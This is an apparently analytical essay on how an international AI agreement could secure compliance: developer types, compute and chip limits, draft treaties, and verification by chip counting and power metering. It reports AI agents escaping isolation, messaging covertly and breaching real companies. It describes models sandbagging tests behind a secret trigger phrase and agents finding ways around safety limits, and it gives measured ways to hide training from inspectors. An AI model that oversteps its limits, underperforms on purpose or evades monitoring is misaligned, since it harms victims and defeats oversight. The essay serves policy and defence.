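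Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme, which he thought was voluntary, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. Altman's promise followed Amodei's, which fits conditional compliance, but public alarm about OpenAI's own agents could explain the timing just as well. Either way, a designer should give more weight to the access evaluators have in November than to what executives promised in September.

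### Companies that did not know what their models were doing

That alarm had started with a test of hacking ability. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, though nobody had asked them to. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

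OpenAI did not know that the agents were communicating, that they had left the test, or, for a week after the attack ended, that they were the attackers. Outside investigators struggled too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that three researchers spent six days at the company. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

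On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The staff who ran the tests presumably believed that the models could not reach real targets. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that Meta had made a similar admission about its own models.

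All three companies say they take safety seriously, and these incidents are good evidence that a sincere promise is not enough. It is less certain that incompetence explains them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and it blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the state is right, OpenAI belongs partly with the developers that save money by skimping on precautions. But this is only one side's case, and the attack would look much the same whether it resulted from incompetence or skimping.

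Practical measures help a developer that is willing to comply but not competent. Outside specialists can check that a test environment is isolated before a test starts, and the developer can keep logs that others can read. A fine may persuade the developer to hire more security staff, but it cannot make it report an incident it has not noticed. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim raised the alarm first, so a compliance mechanism needs a way for victims as well as developers to report.

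### Gap-seekers and objectors

Some companies understand a rule fully and look for ways to stay just outside its restrictions. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower data transfer, which fell outside the restriction. Selling the A800 to China was legal until the government rewrote the rule a year later.

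An AI agreement would create similar gaps. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects firms in non-party states to undercut firms that bear the cost of compliance, and the undercut firms to lobby their own governments against joining. It also warns that parties to an agreement might quietly move forbidden research to countries where nobody is checking. A conditional complier needs reassurance that its rivals are complying, but that reassurance gives a gap-seeker more reason to exploit a gap, because gaps are most profitable when everyone else keeps the rule.

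Objectors are different because they generally state their objections publicly. The Associated Press and CBS News reported that President Trump vowed on 29 September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, and had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied two weeks earlier that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

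Neither Trump nor Zuckerberg announced that he would break a rule. Trump signed the White House accord on the day of his vow, and Zuckerberg's example suggests that he accepts delay when the company itself decides on it. Both object to a general slowdown, and even Amodei partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wanted to slow it down. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

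A narrower rule, such as a requirement to test models for specified dangers, might therefore win over some objectors, but it could be too narrow. Outlook India reported that Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A rule written to suit that view would not cover dangers that arise before release.

Pressure works poorly on an objector that thinks a rule is unfair. India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968, largely because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to have them. An AI treaty that let American and Chinese firms train models forbidden to others would draw the same complaint.

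### Secret state programmes and groups that intend mass harm

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat to hide much of it. The Convention had no inspections, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme largely from defectors, beginning in 1989 with Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes.

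A state could conceal an AI project in a similar way, and its own regulator would not stop it, because fining the laboratory would only move money from one government account to another. The other parties would need their own means of finding the project and a response severe enough to outweigh the advantage the state expects from it. Even that might fail near the end of a race. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a state may decide to take the risk if it believes it can build superintelligence before anyone can stop it.

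Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the clearest precedent for a private group that intends mass harm. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Nine months earlier they had used it in Matsumoto, where eight people died. Aum had recruited science graduates and had enough money to build its own chemical plant. Murder was already illegal in Japan, and another ban would not have changed the group's plans.

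There were warnings about the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Neighbours of one of its compounds complained of strange smells in the summer of 1994, and police later found traces of a sarin by-product in the soil nearby. But after the cult's sarin attack in Matsumoto, police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Aum also tried to make biological weapons and failed, partly for lack of skill. A sufficiently capable AI model might supply some of that skill to a similar group.

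No incentive would bring a group like Aum into compliance. Governments can only deny it chips, model weights and materials, and try to find it in time. Denying it access is much harder once weights are published, although the group would still need hardware and materials.

| Kind of developer | What would secure compliance | What would reveal a breach | What would not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and willing | Clear rules and shared test results | Usually its own report | Penalties that make honest reporting costly |
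| Conditional complier | Strong evidence that rivals comply | Inspections and rivals' complaints | Appeals to act alone |
| Willing but not competent | Technical help and outside checks before risky tests | Victims, logs and outside testers | Promises, or fines on their own |
| Seeking profit from a gap | Quick revision of the rule and penalties larger than the gain | Sales records and work moved abroad | Reassurance about rivals |
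| Opposed on principle | A narrower or fairer rule, backed by domestic law | Often its own public statements | Technical help |
| State-backed and secretive | A high chance of detection and a costly response by other states | Intelligence, defectors and short-notice inspections | Self-reporting and national regulators |
| Intending harm | Nothing; governments must deny it the means | Police work, intelligence and suppliers' reports | Treaties, fines and reassurance |

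### Whether most breaches are mistakes

Scholars of international law have long argued about which of these kinds is typical, though they write about states rather than developers. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that states generally try to keep their treaties, because they negotiate agreements that suit their interests, reconsidering a settled policy takes effort, and they feel obliged to keep their word. They thought breaches usually came from unclear treaty language, lack of capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. They considered sanctions expensive and usually a poor remedy, and preferred openness about what each party was doing, help for those that fell short, and a procedure for settling what the rule meant.

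George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high and enforcement rare, but suspected a selection effect, in which states mostly sign agreements that require little of them and so comply without pressure. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state usually gains by cheating while others comply, and the heavier the punishment must be to deter cheating.

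If a treaty required AI companies to publish safety policies that they already publish, nearly all of them would comply, but this would not show that they would also comply with a treaty requiring them to abandon a profitable model.

Deterring a developer that cares only about money can take a large fine. Such a developer will breach a rule if the gain G exceeds the chance of detection d multiplied by the fine F. Under the EU AI Act, a hypothetical firm with a turnover of €60 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.8 billion. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, its expected fine would be €450 million, and any breach worth more than that would be profitable. The regulator could raise the fine or improve its chance of detecting the breach, and doubling either has the same effect in this formula.

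Chayes and Chayes's account fits careful developers and incompetent ones well. Several open questions about the EU AI Act, such as when a model for internal use is "essential" to a product, come from the sort of unclear language they had in mind, and the Hugging Face incident seems to be at least partly a failure of capacity. Their remedies also partly suit conditional compliers, because openness can reassure these developers.

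Downs and colleagues are more convincing about developers who look for gaps in the rules and states that break them in secret. A clearer rule closes one gap, but a developer with enough to gain will look for the next. The Soviet Union understood the Biological Weapons Convention and was able to obey it, but secretly violated it. Developers who comply only if others do also need some enforcement, because exposing a rival's violation won't reassure them if the rival carries on as before.

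Neither theory helps much with objectors or with groups like Aum. An objector may understand the rule and be able to follow it, but still think it is wrong. If a group wants a catastrophe, no later penalty could outweigh what it gains from cheating.

States usually enforce agreements by retaliating in kind, which also works poorly for AI. If one country breaks a trade agreement by raising a tariff, its partners can raise theirs in return, at a tolerable cost. If one developer trains a forbidden model and the others retaliate by training their own, they add to the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce. An AI agreement would need other penalties, such as losing access to chips or markets.

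Chayes and Chayes may well be right that most breaches of an AI agreement would be mistakes. But the number of breaches is a poor measure of the danger, as the earlier calculation with nine compliant developers and one reckless one showed. Management should be the ordinary response to late reports and failed tests. A limit on training dangerous models, however, would be a deep agreement for anyone who would otherwise train them, and it would need enforcement from the start.

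### Governments, firms and employees

A government, a company and its employees can each want something different, so a developer may not have a single intention. In the hypothetical case of the firm in Singapore, the government might be entirely willing to comply. Singapore joined the EU and 19 other countries in September 2026 in calling for international standards and verification for frontier AI, according to The Straits Times. The firm might still want to train a forbidden model for its own use, and one of its engineers might report the plan or sell the weights.

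An employee's aims can differ from those of his employer and host country, as Abdul Qadeer Khan's did. In the early 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor in a European uranium enrichment project. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where they helped the country build its nuclear weapons.

Employees can also expose a government or company that is cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among its proposed verification methods, partly because neither needs new technology. It is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know about the breach, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A large training project is harder to hide than one engineer with a copy of the weights because it needs many skilled people.

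A mechanism therefore has to work separately at each level. The state must have obligations to the other parties, the firm must be bound by domestic law, and staff must be protected if they report a breach and punished if they steal. Anthropic has recommended that companies with the most advanced models be able to restrain every insider, including the chief executive. This is sensible because a careful company can later appoint a chief executive who is careless.

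### Why ability and conduct are better guides than intention

Intentions also change faster than data centres do. Anthropic replaced its 2025 commitment within ten months. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for a slowdown, though he thinks one made little sense in 2023. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors who checked only the parties they distrusted would have to notice each such change in time.

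Sorting developers this way would also require inspectors to know what each one intends. A hostile developer that knows what inspectors look for can pass as a careful one by publishing a safety policy and signing every pledge. Friendly governments would want their own companies classed as trustworthy, and rivals would dispute every classification. The seven kinds of developer are useful for testing whether a mechanism has a gap, but an inspectorate should not keep a list of which developers belong to each kind.

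A developer's ability is easier to observe than its intentions. Chips, electricity supply, skilled staff and possession of dangerous weights show what it could do if its intentions changed. Nuclear inspectors already work roughly this way. Few governments suspect Japan of building a bomb, but it has long received a large share of inspectors' attention, mainly because it has so much nuclear material and so many plants that handle it.

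Inspectors can also judge developers by their conduct, recording whether they declare training runs on time, let inspectors in, keep their logs and stop when a test shows danger. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusal to cooperate can itself count as a breach, noting that in nuclear non-proliferation other states may presume that a party that blocks inspectors is hiding something. Under such a rule, nobody has to prove a motive before acting.

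The main objection is fairness, because a careful company with many chips would face more inspection than a malicious group with few, and would have reason to resent it. This is a real drawback, and several years of good conduct could justify lighter routine checks. The checks should never end, though, because a developer that planned to cheat would then have reason to behave well until they stopped. Small groups need different treatment, since police may have good evidence of a plot long before the plotters own enough hardware to prompt an inspection.

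Intention still matters after a breach is discovered, when the other parties have some conduct from which to infer a motive. A developer that reports its own accident and repairs the fault should receive a milder response than one that deletes its records, even if their models did the same damage. But when the parties are deciding whom to check, they usually have only promises, so the rule has to start from what developers can build.

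## Choosing what the rule measures and where to set the limit

A rule based on what developers can build must limit something that inspectors can measure without relying on anyone's word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty published by the MIRI Technical Governance Team in November 2025, defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, and a reckless developer and an over-optimistic one would both insist that their model fell short of it. The draft therefore adds numerical limits and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector has to show only that a training run was too large.

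A numerical limit can settle disputes only if the parties also agree how to measure what it limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite. The two governments disagreed about how to convert seismic readings into explosive yields, and in the 1980s Washington accused Moscow of probable violations. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two governments had negotiated better measurements.

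The main things an AI rule could measure are training compute, the number of chips in one place, the developer's size or spending, and what a model can do in tests.

### Training compute

An inspector can estimate the compute used to train a model in two ways and compare the results. The first is a rule of thumb that multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), then by six. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). The second starts from the hardware. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, so each chip must have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second, a third of its maximum at 16-bit precision, which is plausible. If DeepSeek had reported only a tenth of the text, the chips would appear to have run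 at about 3% of their maximum, and an inspector would ask what else they had been used for.

A developer could still misreport by leaving out stages of training, or by calling one long run several short ones. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly enough to include later retraining and large searches for good settings. They also count operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format used, whichever gives the higher total, so switching to a lower-precision format does not lower the count. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most training at 16 bits or fewer, so a company looking for gaps could argue that hardly any of its operations counted.

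Some dangerous projects, such as retraining published weights or building a small model specialised in biology, use too little compute to reach any practical limit. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, tried to cover small biology models by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the figure for other models. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools, better instructions or more time on each problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on such gains, warns that rules aimed at the model itself may achieve less as the gains grow.

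### Chips in one place

Inspectors can count chips before any training begins, but they can't measure training compute that early. Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if their machines exchange data faster than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on the same job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in one building.

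An owner could try to stay under a chip limit by spreading chips across several addresses or moving them around. The draft forbids both, but enforcement depends on someone detecting them. A state could also leave a whole facility off its register. The projects most likely to fall outside a chip limit are those that need few chips, such as retraining somebody else's model, and those that train slowly across many small sites. The same chips can also run a customer-service chatbot or train a forbidden model, so inspectors can use a chip limit to decide where to look, but not to show by itself that anyone has broken the rule.

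### The size or spending of the developer

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares small companies. Revenue is fairly easy to check from tax records and audited accounts in a country with honest auditors.

A developer's size, measured by revenue or spending, is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, an American startup, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. A state laboratory may have no revenue at all, and its government can hide the budget. Spending on a particular model is also hard to define. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, based on an assumed rental price for chips and excluding earlier research and failed experiments. A criminal group would spend less than any limit high enough to exempt ordinary firms. Size is a reasonable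 way to decide who can afford a long compliance report, but an international limit on dangerous models should not depend on it.

### The limits in draft treaties

The MIRI draft sets three compute limits as well as the limit on chips:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, data and compute estimate before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list.
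- Above 10^23 FLOP, the draft prohibits retraining an existing model.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it prohibits training altogether, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with 2025 methods, and because it leaves some room for those methods to improve. The limit is already restrictive, at about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. The retraining limit deals with the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so governments can't stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications.

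The chip limit was set to match the compute limits. By the paper's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an unmonitored cluster could not practically complete a prohibited training run from scratch. The retraining limit is less secure because, at the same speed, those chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. A patient group could therefore break it without owning enough hardware to attract an inspection.

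Miotti's 2023 treaty also prohibits models above 10^24 FLOP and requires regulation above 10^21, with safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities. Miotti gives no detailed reason for either figure, beyond calling compute an imperfect proxy for capability. His ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would outlaw keeping copies of many open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

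Other drafts set far higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the MIRI limits with those in three other proposals from 2025, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, by Aguirre, and by Miotti and co-authors. The last two columns of the table below convert the proposals' limits on computing speed into numbers of chips.

| Draft | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Chips regulated above (H100-equivalents) | Chips banned above (H100-equivalents) |
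|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | No figure | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 | No figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | About 100 | About 10,000 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | About 1,000 | About 100,000 |

The limits in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000, and Miotti has publicly supported both. Negotiators should treat all these figures as judgements about how much risk to accept.

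### How a compute limit ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed compute limit permits more capable models every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a run that takes C FLOP today will take C/r^t FLOP after t years. A run that takes 10^26 FLOP today will therefore take only 10^24 FLOP after log 100 ÷ log r years.

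| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 10^26 run to shrink to 10^24 | Time for a 16-chip limit to shrink to one chip | Error in a limit left alone for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 27-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years | 216-fold |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 1 year | 4,096-fold |

Scher and colleagues use the 3-fold rate, which they take from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year, so the 6-fold rate is just outside the interval and the 16-fold rate is far outside it. The faster rates are still worth planning for because the study's data ended in 2023 and covered how well models predict text, which is only loosely related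 to how well they can attack a power grid.

Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design that nearly all large language models use, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. After another invention of that size, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as a limit of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP allowed before. However, these rates, like the lag estimates, come from a period of open research, and the MIRI draft would restrict research into more efficient training, partly to slow the fall in compute needed.

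Each time the limit is lowered, inspectors have more developers to watch. At the 8-bit arithmetic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 10,000 H100s nearly four months. The chips alone would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices, which limits the field to large companies and governments. A run of 10^24 operations needs only 100 chips for the same time. Those would cost about $3 million, which many universities, medium-sized firms and well-funded criminal groups could afford, and Aum Shinrikyo probably could have too.

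The number of places to consider also rises. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Most have nothing to do with training AI, but an inspectorate would need some reason to rule each one out, and small sites are harder to find. Cheaper chips and better methods for training over slow connections would add to the total.

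Lowering the limit to keep up would affect more and more harmless users. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so some academic groups would be monitored from the first day. If the compute needed fell 3-fold a year and the limits followed, the monitoring threshold would drop from 10^22 to 10^20 FLOP in 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^20 FLOP in under two hours, and a single chip can do it in little more than a day. A doctoral student would then need two foreign inspectors in the room to run an ordinary experiment. Scher and colleagues accept that the trend would eventually make home computers dangerous, that monitoring them might be impossible, and that it would be wrong to try. This is their main argument for restricting research. It is strong if a compute limit has to last for decades, but much weaker for an agreement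 meant to last three or four years.

### Limits on what a model can do

A capability limit would not become outdated in this way. A model that can shut down a power grid is equally dangerous whether its developer trained it with 10^26 FLOP or 10^23. A capability limit would also cover retrained and specialised models while leaving large harmless ones alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines capability thresholds as specific abilities that may pose unacceptable risk to society without precautions. The Forum, an industry body, would like to set limits on risk itself once reliable estimates exist, but it considers this much harder because there is little historical data and models may fail in new ways.

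Capability thresholds have political support too. In September 2026, Singapore joined the call for international standards and verification, which no American or Chinese leader signed. The signatories asked UN members to consider an institution that would also bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement does not specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders proposed a meeting as the response to crossing one, which makes the thresholds easier to set, since a false alarm that causes a meeting does far less harm than one that stops a company's work. In Washington, Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, similarly accepts compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions that focus on capability and change over time.

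The MIRI researchers would also prefer to limit capabilities. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Testing after training is too late if the danger is that the model escapes or somebody steals it. Testing during training helps, and the MIRI draft lets the inspectorate demand intermediate copies of a model and pause the run if the copies look worrying. But inspectors can do that only if they know about the run, so even under a capability rule they would need to track compute or chips to find it.

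Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. If a model completes a dangerous task, it has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may have used the wrong instructions or tools. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to avoid underestimating the model among the features that developers' policies share. A developer that wanted its model to be underestimated could train it to fail a chemistry test unless the question contained a secret phrase. The developer would have a motive, because crossing the threshold would cost it money, as GovAI observed of Anthropic's old policy.

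Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that a UN scientific panel warned, on the day of the leaders' call, that AI agents might learn to understand their developers' safety limits and find ways around them. A model that could do this might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Even honest testers can disagree widely, as DeepSeek and CAISI did about how far V4 Pro was behind the frontier.

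Compute is therefore the better measure for deciding whom to inspect and when, and capability tests are better for deciding what a developer may do next. The EU AI Act already combines them loosely, by letting a developer above its compute threshold argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. An international version should be stricter about who runs the tests. It should also make it easier for inspectors to move a model up a level after a bad result than for a developer to move it down after a good one.

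### Several levels instead of one line

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked research institute in Beijing, argues for graded risk levels instead of one fixed line. An essay published on China-US Focus makes a compatible proposal for a committee of American and Chinese officials and outside experts to maintain and update a list of indicators for dangers such as hazardous autonomy and power-seeking.

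Under a rule with several levels, a model that could help an amateur hacker might have to undergo outside testing. A model that could attack a power company on its own might need strong protection against theft and a ban on publishing its weights. If a model could evade its developer's control, the developer would have to stop training it. With a single limit, a small test error can decide between no duties and a complete ban, and every developer has reason to stop just short of the limit. With several levels, the same error changes a developer's duties less, so companies and governments have less reason to fight over each result. Conditional compliers can also accept stricter duties in steps and see whether their rivals do the same.

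The drawback of graded levels is that each one gives the parties another definition to dispute, and a government that dislikes the top level can keep insisting that a model belongs one level below. A graded rule still needs a fixed limit, because if no level prohibits anything, a developer can pass through all of them just by doing more paperwork.

A rule could also base a threshold on incidents, which victims can often observe without the developer's help. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said the US and China would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely trigger. An incident threshold can't prevent the first accident, but several small accidents would be good evidence that the limits on training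 are too high.

### Revising a limit without a new treaty

If every change to a limit needed fresh ratification, the limit would be years out of date before it took effect. Drafters usually avoid this by letting the parties change the figures through a quicker procedure than the rest of the treaty requires. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, if the parties fail to reach consensus, a special majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list. The change binds every party without a new ratification.

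Even simplified procedures for updating a treaty can be slow. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The parties used a simplified procedure to add that class of chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. In that time, a compute requirement falling 3-fold a year would shrink about 12-fold.

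Miotti's treaty provides for a conference at least once a year to review the limit. It also provides for an agency that could adjust the limit, or lift the ban given compelling evidence that the agency could build such systems safely. The MIRI draft allows faster changes. Its technical body can test new models and change the limits, subject to a veto by the United States or China. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director can immediately change a compute limit, the chip limit or the boundary of forbidden research for 30 days. Only fundamental changes need a formal amendment.

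After the 30 days, an emergency change lapses unless the United States and China both approve it. A government whose companies would lose from a lower limit could therefore restore the old one by doing nothing. It would be safer to write a yearly reduction, perhaps 3-fold, into the treaty and require both governments to agree before suspending it. The limit might then fall faster than the technology improved, burdening harmless users for no benefit. If it did, tests of newly trained models just below the limit would show that their abilities had stopped rising from one year to the next.

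## Checking developers that report their work

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know what developers are doing with their chips, and the easiest way to start is to require developers to report it. After a developer reports, inspectors count the chips, compare the recorded work with what those chips could have done, re-run samples of the work, and test the resulting model. They must do this without taking the developer's secrets.

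Suppose an agreement allows large training runs under supervision, and a developer declares 10,000 chips at one site and a 90-day run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What the developer hands over

Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership, which list sites and chips, from declarations of use, which cover what the chips did. A declaration of use includes the training code, the data, the final weights and the copies of the weights that the developer saved during training.

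A list of sites is not especially sensitive. Even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Code and weights are far more sensitive, so the developer can keep these files and give inspectors only a hash of each one, which is a short string that a program calculates from the file. Changing any part of the file changes the string, and nobody can work out the file from the string. If inspectors later ask for a file, the developer has to produce one with the same hash, so it can't rewrite its records after learning which ones the inspectors want to see.

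Harack, Trager and colleagues call this a cryptographic commitment in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Both of their main schemes for checking data centres depend on such commitments.

Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If an agreement set its limit as low as the 16 chips in the MIRI draft, inspectors would need much finer methods at the smaller sites or would have to be there in person.

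### Counting the chips

Governments could start counting chips almost immediately if they agreed to admit inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Baker and colleagues also propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

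A less intrusive method would have each chip prove its location. Servers at known places send the chip a signal, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. But someone who extracted the key could send the replies from a different machine, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security before inspectors can rely on this method.

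*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests a longer list, modelled on the inventories that nuclear plants send to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A data centre would report its processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems as well as its AI chips. The extra items would help inspectors catch mistakes and lies. For example, an inspector could question a site that declared 10,000 chips but had enough cooling for 20,000.

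### Comparing the record with what the chips could have done

Once inspectors know how many chips there are, they can estimate how much work the chips did. This is called compute accounting. If each of the 10,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that on average, then over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

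The developer declared 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so about 6 × 10^24 FLOP is unexplained. That is almost twice the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3.

The estimate assumes that the chip count is right, that the chips ran for all 90 days, that 10^15 is the correct speed for the number format in use, and that average use was 40%. The last assumption matters most here. At 32%, the chips would have performed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and nothing would be missing. At 50%, the unexplained amount would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Low use can have many innocent causes, such as breakdowns and chips waiting for data, so a gap like this justifies requesting the maintenance logs but doesn't prove a violation. To be sure that less than 10^24 FLOP was missing, inspectors would have to know the average use to within about 1.3 percentage points.

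Inspectors could ask the developer how much computation it did, but a developer with something to hide would lie. An electricity meter isn't a reliable substitute, even though every operation uses energy and the developer can't easily fake a meter that it doesn't control. The energy per operation varies a lot with the number format, the values being multiplied, and the chip's clock speed and voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same meter reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

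Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work a developer could hide from a power meter on Nvidia A100 chips. They express hidden work as a percentage of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, so it can exceed 100% if the hidden work uses a faster format. With a perfect meter and no other information, inspectors could not rule out hidden work of 116%. The 116% figure rests on assumptions that all favour the cheater, but a schedule the researchers designed to leave total energy unchanged still hid at least 41%. The upper limit fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case, in which inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the conditions they had observed.

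If the same percentages applied to the 10,000-chip site, which can perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at full speed, even the best case of 5.9% would leave room for a run of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, several times larger than the MIRI draft allows. Compute accounting seems accurate enough to enforce a ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP, but much too coarse to enforce one on runs above 10^24 FLOP.

Meters may be more useful for telling what kind of work a site is doing. In a large training run, the chips process a batch of data together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that rhythm in simulated data. When an operator claimed only to be answering users' requests and did not disguise its training, their method caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate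 of 1%. Of the eight disguises they tried, only one worked. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small trials the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result, which would put off a developer that was cheating to save money.

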